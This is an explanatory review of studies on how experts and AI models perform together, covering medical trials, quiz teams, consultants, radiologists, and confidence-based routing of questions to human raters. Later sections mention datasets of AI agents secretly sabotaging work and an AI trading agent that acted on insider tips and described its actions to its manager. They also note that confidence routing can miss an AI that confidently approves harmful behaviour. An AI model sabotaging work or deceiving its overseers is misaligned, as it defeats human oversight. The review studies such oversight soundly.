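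This kind of scoring could miss bad advice that physicians had accepted, so the researchers also rated how harmful the answers might be. They judged 4.2% of the assisted answers and 2.9% of the unassisted ones highly likely to cause harm, but gave a medium likelihood to 8.5% of the assisted answers and 11.4% of the unassisted ones. The share that could cause severe harm was nearly the same, at 7.7% with assistance and 7.5% without. So there is no clear sign that GPT-4 made physicians' plans safer or more dangerous.

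These results fit the idea that physicians rise to about the level of their model. But the trial used only one model, so it can't show that a better one would have raised their scores further.

### Quiz teams that beat their AI

In quiz matches, experts outperformed their AI. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments with 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI systems. Entrants in an open competition had built the systems from models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and the systems answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. Before each round, every team of up to three people picked two AI teammates, which they knew only by nicknames.

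On the questions that tested joint answers, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI, and chose a final answer. The matches produced 1,440 such decisions.

| Answer | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
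| At least one player or AI answer right at the start | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The score in the third row requires perfect hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which AI to believe on a given question. The teams still beat that score by about four points. This was possible because the players knew some answers that neither AI did, and because discussion sometimes produced a right answer that nobody had started with.

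The two versions of this paper describe one study, with the same title, research team, 24 matches and 1,440 decisions. In the ACL conference version, Gor and colleagues give the final accuracy as 81.4% in a table and 81.3% in the text, but the small differences don't affect the result.

The teams' remaining errors are the best evidence here for a limit on the model's side. Teams got 18.3% of questions wrong. On 18.8% of questions, neither the players nor the AIs began with the right answer, and Gor and colleagues report that teams reached a right answer in 5.5% of cases where everyone had started out wrong. If they mean 5.5% of all questions, that leaves 13.3% of questions where nobody began with the right answer and the team never found it. If they mean 5.5% of the questions that nobody knew, such questions make up an even larger share of the errors. So at least seven in ten of the teams'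 errors came from a lack of knowledge, and better judgement about whom to believe could have prevented only the rest. Stronger players could have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but the AIs were already the more accurate source.

Players did sometimes misjudge the AIs. By the researchers' count, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI answer in 1.7%. They did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, missing the right answer 64.5% of the time. Even this failure was partly due to the model, since a better AI would have confirmed fewer mistakes.

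Another kind of question tested whether players would let an AI answer unsupervised. Anyone on a team, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their attempts and the players in 20.0%. Teams could silence an AI for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine scored more by doing so than they would have by leaving it on. Teams usually silenced the AI late, but still got 79% of the gain they could have made with perfect foresight.

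These conditions favored synergy. The question writers targeted the weaknesses of both people and AI, so the two were likely to fail on different questions. The players also learned from seeing how their AI teammates performed. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of times that players picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people no such chance to learn. A doctor working with one AI, on cases that weren't selected to target the weaknesses of both, may find it much harder to beat the AI.

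### What a weak model does

If the quality of joint answers tracks the quality of the model, a model that is bad at a task should make its users worse at that task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the best-known case, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" in the title means that AI may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to a person.

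The researchers gave about half the consultants 18 tasks that GPT-4 did well, all about inventing and marketing a new shoe. On average, graders scored the work of consultants without AI at 4.38 out of 10, those with GPT-4 at 5.68, and those who also received videos and documents on writing prompts at 5.86. Both groups with GPT-4 finished more tasks and worked faster.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, as did 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the prompting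 materials.

GPT-4 also made the consultants' mistakes harder to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer judged the assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including those that were wrong.

The article's main results don't include a score for GPT-4 alone on the brand task. If it was nearly always wrong, as the design intended, most of its users still did better than it did, so they weren't simply copying it, even though using it made their answers worse. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers expect newer models to be able to do such tasks.

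*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested a still less reliable adviser on 3,132 non-expert online participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, because text on the internet rarely mentions them. The adviser was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In most of the experiments, participants saw one of three saved answers from the model.

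When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those who could see its advice answered 9.2% correctly. Everyone could say "I don't know", and in the first experiment people did so on 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. Where the researchers asked participants how confident they were, the average was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Participants with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

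When the model is almost always wrong, the joint score nearly equals the catch rate. A catch rate of about 9% means these users' answers depended heavily on the model, and a better model would probably have helped them a lot. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the other five correctly.

### Assistants of three sizes

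A more direct test is to give similar people models of different strength. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* with 112 online participants. The participants, who had no experience in the subject, answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages and earned a bonus for correct answers. Each had the manual and a chatbot that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searched the manual for relevant passages and wrote an answer from them.

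The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three Llama models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Models with more parameters are usually more capable. To get the AI-alone score, the researchers gave the chatbot each question once, in its original wording.

Participants beat that score with all three models. Those with the 8-billion-parameter model did significantly better than those with the 3-billion one, but results with the 8- and 70-billion models did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). Froma and colleagues conclude that working with people closed the gap between the two larger models. That is plausible, but those groups had 37 and 38 participants, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

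Participants seem to have made up for a weaker model partly by revising their prompts. In the chat logs, most began by pasting in the question. When that failed, they split it into parts, added context or gave the chatbot passages they had found in the manual. The AI-alone condition allowed none of this, so part of the participants' advantage came from having more attempts. They could also read the answer in the manual. They reported using only the manual for 7% of answers, and both the manual and the chatbot for another 25%.

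Participants beat the AI alone, but the experiment doesn't establish synergy because no group had the manual without the chatbot. It therefore can't show whether participants did better with the chatbot than they would have with the manual alone.

Participants could not correct all of the chatbot's errors. One question was how long a plane takes to turn around in the air at the standard rate. The chatbot often gave the time for a full circle, and many participants copied it without noticing that turning around takes only half a circle.

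The model therefore seems to have limited the joint answer at the bottom of the range and much less, if at all, at the top. Merali found no such limit across the thirteen models he tested. Perhaps a model has to be good enough to find and summarise the right passage, and further capability then helps little with looking things up. HealthBench may differ because a better draft keeps earning marks for content that the physician would not have thought to include.

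### Could better checking have prevented the losses?

Those who think the human is the limit have a good reply to the consulting and film experiments. A wrong answer from a model does no damage unless somebody accepts it. Most consultants could solve the brand problem without GPT-4, so the ones who got it wrong with GPT-4 often had the skill to do better. The film participants could have admitted that they didn't know. Each loss required both a wrong answer and a user who accepted it, so comparing people with and without the assistant can't show which of the two was the limit.

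An experiment can separate them by holding one constant. Marcoccia and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed the participants' incentive to be careful. In three of their experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither when participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
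| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Participants who had the AI got five to seven percentage points more of their answers right when money was at stake. The model hadn't changed, so that part of the loss was a failure of oversight. The money led participants to ask for advice less often when it came only on request, and it must have led them to overrule the advice more often when it appeared automatically. They still did much worse than people without AI, though larger stakes might have closed more of the gap.

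Other evidence comes from experiments that change the model. In Froma's comparison of the two smaller Llama models, similar people did better with the stronger one. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied the accuracy of an AI's answers. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and paying them for accuracy did not remove the effect. HealthBench also compares two generations of model, but its marking makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement was in the medical content.

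The 2025 management trial can't separate the two explanations, because it used a single model and let the physicians use it as they liked. The main comparison in the consulting experiment can't either. But the two groups of consultants with GPT-4 differed only in whether they had received the prompting materials. On the brand task, the group with the materials did about ten points worse, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. That group also finished sooner, which may mean that they checked less. On the shoe tasks, where GPT-4's output was good, the materials slightly improved the consultants' work.

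## The view that the limit is how expert and model are combined

If the prompting materials did make consultants worse at the brand task, the cause must have been how they used GPT-4, since the model was the same. People who hold the third view expect such differences to be common. They could come from who answers first, what the expert sees of the model's work, or which cases the expert and the model each decide. If they are right, a company could get better answers without training its experts or buying a better model.

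### A chatbot built for working together

In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians using the model scored well below the model alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same researchers, followed up on this result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They wrote a long set of standing instructions that made GPT-4 follow a fixed procedure, without retraining it.

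The new trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them residents. A facilitator first showed them how to paste the whole case into the system. They then had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases and the marking scheme came from the earlier trial.

The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups. The 27 in the AI-first group read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answer. The 43 in the AI-second group wrote an answer using ordinary resources, pasted it into the system with the case, and then kept or revised it. In both groups the system could also produce a synthesis, a table of the possible diagnoses that showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one, with the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then question the AI about any of it.

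| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results |

Physicians did better with the AI than with ordinary resources, by 9.9 points when the AI came first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 when it came second (4.0 to 9.6). The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so that group's gain compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's analysis. Some of that gain may come from looking at the case again, which the study can't rule out because no group revised its answers without the AI.

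In the earlier trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored only two points higher than physicians without it. The scores for ordinary resources and for the AI alone differed little between the two trials, so Everett and colleagues conclude that the larger gain came from the tailored system rather than from a better model. That is plausible, but neither trial randomized physicians between the tailored system and ordinary ChatGPT. The physicians in the later trial also knew the technology better, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. And they had learned to paste in the full case, so the AI couldn't miss something because a physician had left it out. A short demonstration by a facilitator might have produced much of the same gain with ordinary ChatGPT.

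The trial randomised whether the AI came first, and the order made little difference to the total score. Total scores were three points higher when the AI came first (interval −1.7 to 7.6). Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, were 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was not really independent. The instructions told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but that answer was already in the conversation. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's proposed diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answer and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A physician may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has only repeated the physician's own ideas. Designers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before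 it receives the physician's answer.

### What "not statistically different" means here

Everett and colleagues report that physicians using the system did not differ significantly from the AI alone (p = 0.20). If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, but this doesn't show that the gap is zero.

The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap, but a rough one can be calculated. The AI's 90% is five points above the AI-first score, and its 87% is five points above the AI-second score. With a p-value of 0.20, a five-point gap implies an interval from about −3 to 13 points. So the physicians may have scored slightly above the AI, or they may have scored below it by nearly as much as the physicians in the first trial seem to have.

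The AI's score is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 answers, five for each case. It may also be a little too low, because the system suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the graders marked only the first three, which may not have been the best. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders, so it was too small to establish whether there was a smaller difference between physicians and the AI. To show that physicians match the AI, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as a match, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

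The trial therefore gives good evidence that physicians do better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but no evidence that the two together do better than either alone (synergy). In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's analysis. The trial also doesn't show whether the physicians were still making the AI's answers worse.

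### How radiologists weigh an AI's advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to find out how experts go wrong when they combine an AI's opinion with their own, which the trial can't show. The experiment had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The AI was an image classifier rather than a language model, and it gave the probability that each condition was present.

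Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They reported their own probability for each condition and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it saw only the X-ray. Its advice moved their estimates 18% closer to its own but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists and slightly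 more accurate than the AI alone.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's advice improved radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the AI gave an intermediate probability. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the answers of those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient didn't have the condition.

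Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also found that the radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

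### Counting the same shadow twice

To illustrate the second error, suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A patient's X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Under Bayes' rule, the radiologist should multiply the odds by six, which gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI then reports 40% too.

If the AI also started from 10% and based its report on the same shadow, the report adds no new information, and the right answer is still 40%. But suppose the AI found a separate sign that the radiologist missed, also six times as common in pneumonia. Then the radiologist should multiply the odds by six again, which gives 36 to 9, or 80%.

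A radiologist who always treats the AI's report as separate evidence will reach 80% in both cases. The last column of the table adds the other error, giving the AI's evidence half its proper weight. This multiplies the odds by the square root of six, about 2.45.

| Basis of the AI's 40% | Correct probability | Treated as separate, full weight | Treated as separate, half weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
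| The same shadow | 40% | 80% | 62% |
| A separate sign | 80% | 80% | 62% |

The radiologist who makes both errors ends at 62% either way, which is too high if the AI detected the same shadow and too low if it detected something new. Suppose this radiologist treats anyone whose probability is above 50%. If the AI detected the same shadow, the radiologist now treats a patient they would have left untreated without the AI, which was the right decision on the evidence, even though they learned nothing new.

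The example also suggests why predictions in the middle range were the most harmful. When only 10% of patients have the disease, a predicted probability of 40% is evidence that this patient has it, even though the number sounds non-committal. A radiologist who has already accounted for that evidence will overreact by counting it again.

Underweighting alone would be much less harmful. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, changes a decision only when the full correction would have changed it too. They miss some of the benefit of the advice but never do worse for having received it. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for their model, so double counting is the more serious problem.

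In Krass's interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, proposes training people to combine probabilities better. He also proposes training AI systems on information that their users aren't already using, so that users would be right to treat the AI's report as separate evidence. This second remedy could mean choosing a model that scores lower alone, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, an AI-assisted summary of a discussion with Moehring. If a weaker model that uses different information from its users would help more than a stronger one that uses the same information, a company that picks its assistant by its score alone may pick the wrong one. This remains a proposal, and the radiology experiment didn't compare two such models.

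### Fact-checkers and a very confident AI

Moehring also describes an experiment in which people checked whether statements were true. The AI, again a classifier, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, people who saw its estimate did worse than the AI alone. They sometimes overrode the AI even when its estimate was 95%.

Such an override is hard to justify if the 95% is reliable, because the odds are then 19 to 1 that the statement is true. A fact-checker should call it false only with separate evidence that is more than 19 times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true, and a vague doubt is much weaker than that.

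Moehring says that the fact-checkers' main error was to overrate their own evidence, while the radiologists judged theirs about right but gave the AI's too little weight. The right remedy may therefore vary by profession. Practice with the AI's predictions might help radiologists, but fact-checkers may first need to learn how often they themselves are wrong. Moehring gives no accuracy figures in the interview, so it is unclear how much these errors reduce accuracy.

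For the cases where the AI is very confident, there is a simpler remedy, which is not to ask a person at all.

### Letting the model's confidence decide

*Routing* means deciding case by case whether the human or the model gives the answer. The simplest rule compares a confidence score for each of the model's answers with a threshold. If the score is higher, the model's answer stands. Otherwise a person answers.

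The benefit is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of cases that go to people, *h* the people's accuracy on those cases, and *m* the model's accuracy on the same cases. Compared with using the model for everything, routing changes overall accuracy by

q(h − m).

As with overruling the AI, people don't have to be better than the model overall, only on the cases they receive.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

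The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. A majority vote of about five human raters, who were online workers rather than experts, was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Those sentences were 14.6% of the total, so sending them to people should add 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to the AI's accuracy. Accuracy with this routing was 89.3%, as expected.

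The researchers then gave raters AI help on low-confidence sentences. They tested nine versions, which differed in how much of the AI's work the raters saw. The only version that significantly improved accuracy showed search results and quoted evidence but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this version raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

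Routing combined with this evidence-only help reached 91.3%. Without routing, raters with the AI's help did better than raters without it but still didn't match the AI alone. This is the best support for the third view so far, because the same model and the same kind of people did worse than the AI alone under one arrangement and better under another.

Some of the gain may not last. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they report the results, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. The 91.3% came from a later experiment open to people who had already taken part, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a further round with practised raters, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing still helped, with 90.3% accuracy, but the quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing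 raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them worse. An arrangement that helps beginners may therefore hold them back once they have improved.

### When confidence doesn't reveal the errors

Routing helped much less in a broader test reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew questions from nine existing datasets covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. More than 420 online participants, again not experts, also answered the questions. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose the thresholds, then tested the routing rules on the rest.

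On those 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of participants 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain over GPT-5-mini of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing a gain that small from luck.

The participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The routing rules captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

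The confidence scores were a large part of the problem. Routing works only if the model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong, but on the deception questions GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Scores can be useless for routing even if they are *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that was right on 69% of questions and always gave 69% as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't show which questions to send to a person. Finding the model's errors also doesn't help if people would get those questions wrong too, which was often the case here.

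Xu and colleagues also tested AI help on questions where the model's confidence was low, showing participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised participants' accuracy on the 122 such test questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The 0.6-point difference is less than one question, so the assisted participants did about as well as the model. Most of their improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

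In another arrangement, the model split each question into smaller parts, people answered the parts on which the model was unsure, and the model combined the answers. This helped with questions about long documents, but it got none of the deception questions right, where the task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was acting suspiciously. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening, so nobody considered whether the AI was deceptive. Better participants or more effort on those parts would not have fixed this.

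Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the ability to send people the right questions and help them catch the AI's mistakes, rather than people's accuracy. Their results support this only in part. Better routing could have added up to 8.9 points, far more than they achieved, but that maximum would also have been higher if people had got more of the hard questions right. Experts might well have answered more of the specialist questions correctly.

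The errors showed some pattern that a better rule could use. On one deception dataset, people detected attempts at social manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. On a set of factual questions, people did well when a single search was enough, and the model did well when the answer required combining several facts. A router could use the type of question as well as the model's confidence, though nobody has yet shown that this works on new questions.

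### Giving people and AI separate jobs

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed separating the roles of physicians and AI, rather than having them make each judgement together. One way to do this is to divide the cases between them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated such a division for chest X-rays. They used the AI's prediction for each patient to choose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the prediction, weighing the harm of wrong diagnoses against the cost of the radiologist's time. Most patients were assigned to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Few were assigned to a radiologist with the AI, the usual arrangement in practice, because radiologists often misused the prediction.

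A person and an AI can also divide the steps of a single case. In the evidence-only version of Jain's experiment, the AI searched for evidence and a person made the judgement. The quiz teams that beat their AIs likewise agreed on an answer before they saw any AI advice, so at least their first opinion was their own. Dividing the steps this way keeps a person involved in every case, which takes more human work than letting the AI decide some cases alone.

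The main objection to dividing cases between people and AI is that it depends on reliable confidence scores. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that many AI raters may not have well-calibrated confidence, and on Xu's deception questions the scores fail completely. Failures of oversight could also matter most in cases of deception, because an AI that confidently approves harmful behaviour would never send the case to a person.

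Even good confidence scores leave many of the AI's errors unreviewed. Jain's AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences. Of these, 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people, and the other 125, slightly more than half, were among those the AI decided alone. Raising the threshold would send more of the AI's errors to people, but it would also send them many sentences on which the AI is more accurate than they are, so overall accuracy could fall. An organisation might accept lower overall accuracy if an undetected confident error is especially harmful, as it may be in medicine.

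An organisation can test the scores before relying on them by having experts check a sample of the AI's answers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem of releasing as many AI answers as possible without review while still meeting the standard that experts set for their own work. The paper derives a minimum amount of expert effort that this requires, so routing reduces the need for expert judgement but doesn't remove it. The checks would also have to continue because people's accuracy on the routed cases can change, as the practised raters showed.

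Those who think the human is the limit could argue that the radiology results support their view, since the loss came from errors in radiologists' reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues find that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence, it would be best to give many more patients to a radiologist with the AI. The disagreement is then about whether it is easier to correct the expert or to design around the errors. In the experiment, the radiologists studied 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started but still made both errors. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

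Longer experience with an AI may help more. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was reliable or stopped questioning it, and the change in agreement alone can't show which. Patient deaths did not change.

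## Whether experts catch the model's mistakes

The falling rejection rate among those radiologists could mean that they had become better at recognizing the AI's false alerts, or that they had stopped checking. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the radiologists still rejected false alerts.

The three views differ most on whether experts catch the model's mistakes. An expert who reliably catches errors and seldom overrules correct answers is worth keeping however good the model is, because the model could not have corrected those errors alone. An expert who catches almost no errors can hardly improve the model's answers but can still make them worse, and so falls below the threshold in the break-even formula however accurate the model is. If people catch few errors under any procedure, their ability to spot errors limits the quality of joint answers. If they catch many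 more when the procedure changes, the limit is how the person and the model work together. If they already catch nearly every error a person could catch, only a better model will improve the joint answers.

Overall accuracy can't settle this. The useful figure is people's accuracy on the questions that the model gets wrong.

### More help, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues measured that figure with and without AI help. In July and August 2026, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Each of their 3,957 questions received three judgements in each of three conditions. The raters were not specialists in the subjects. They came from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks on the recruitment platform Prolific, and were paid $15 for a session of about an hour.

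The questions came from eight datasets. In the largest (1,227 questions), raters judged whether proposed answers about different cultures were true. In three others, they judged which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred (800), whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it (640), and whether an AI's last message was deceptive (464). The other four contained reasoning puzzles (300), factual questions that require a web search (300), questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently (120), and records of AI agents that may have been secretly sabotaging their work (106). The researchers picked datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so there were many errors to catch.

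The study tested two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument, without stating its confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. The rater could edit those answers, answered the remaining questions, and reviewed a final answer that Gemini put together.

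As before, the score is the most common answer among three raters. The table separates the questions each model got right on its own from those it got wrong. The figures for the model's right answers are calculated from the published shares.

| Condition | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
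| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Split questions from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Raters' overall accuracy hardly changed because large gains on questions the model got right and large losses on questions it got wrong roughly cancelled out. Out of every 100 questions, Sonnet alone got about 65 right and 35 wrong. Raters who saw its candidate answers got about five more of those 65 right, but nearly six fewer of the other 35. With Gemini's split questions, raters gained about seven right answers where Gemini was right and lost about five where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by two points, even though they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors.

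On the questions that the researchers held back for testing, raters helped by the split questions scored 66.5%, slightly more than Gemini alone (64.9%) or unassisted raters (64.6%). They beat Gemini even though they caught fewer of its errors, because they also changed fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. Across all the questions, the share of right answers they changed to wrong ones fell from about 22% to 11%.

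But an organisation that employs people to find what the model missed gains nothing from right answers the model already had. If the raters had seen Sonnet's candidates, a perfect selector would be right on only about 72.5% of questions, down from 78.0% without help, because the raters would share more of Sonnet's mistakes. Help also made raters less accurate on questions where errors could be dangerous. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split questions.

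Showing raters alternative answers did not stop them from adopting the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the reply preferences. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have written stronger arguments for the answer it preferred.

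In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after getting insider tips, then told its manager about the tips while denying that it had acted on them directly. The reference answer is that this message isn't deceptive, because it discloses the tips' role. All three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, but they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

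The split questions often left little for the rater to do. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller answers before the rater saw them. Splitting a question could also mislead raters when Gemini knew the answer. One question asked for a Danish film director, identified by the number of years between his birth and the births of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw its partial answers instead. Each rater started from a different partial answer, and they named three different directors, all wrong.

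The drop in corrections is large, but Shi and colleagues warn that the help may not have caused it. They recruited people separately for each condition, and their records don't show whether assignment was random. They also identified the model's errors from a separate run, not from the advice that raters saw. This difference matters most for questions about facts and cultures, where the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. With candidate answers, accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26.3 points, which may reflect the assistant's lack of a search tool more than people's willingness to check. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the small set of questions about treating groups differently.

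### Combining the answers afterwards

If AI assistance makes people repeat the model's errors, an organisation could collect the human and AI answers separately and choose between them later. Human answers are valuable for this because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with the unassisted raters' errors. As a result, the raters corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall.

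It is hard to know when to use the human answer instead of the model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing between the answers in hindsight for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better source, human or model. For Sonnet and unassisted raters, the best rules gained about one of a possible twelve points over Sonnet alone.

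Most of the missed corrections were in the datasets on deception, sabotage and unsafe tasks. Three routing rules, one based on how consistently the model answered and two based on the question's text, all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections in those datasets. In the other five datasets, the share missed by all three was only 3% or 4%. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked, so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer. Routing needs a signal other than the model's confidence to catch this kind of error.

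Asking the assisted raters instead would not have solved the problem. In the insider-trading case, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the question to a person, but a rater who had seen Sonnet's candidates would have repeated a mistake that an unassisted rater would have corrected.

### What expertise adds

Non-specialists may give up their own judgement easily because they have little reason to trust it, while experts should have more to check the model against. A study of skin-disease diagnosis by researchers at MIT and elsewhere supports this, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous, and primary care clinicians listed the possible diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Both groups saw an AI's prediction. Some participants saw it with only a confidence level, and others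 also saw similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the picture, or an explanation written by a language model.

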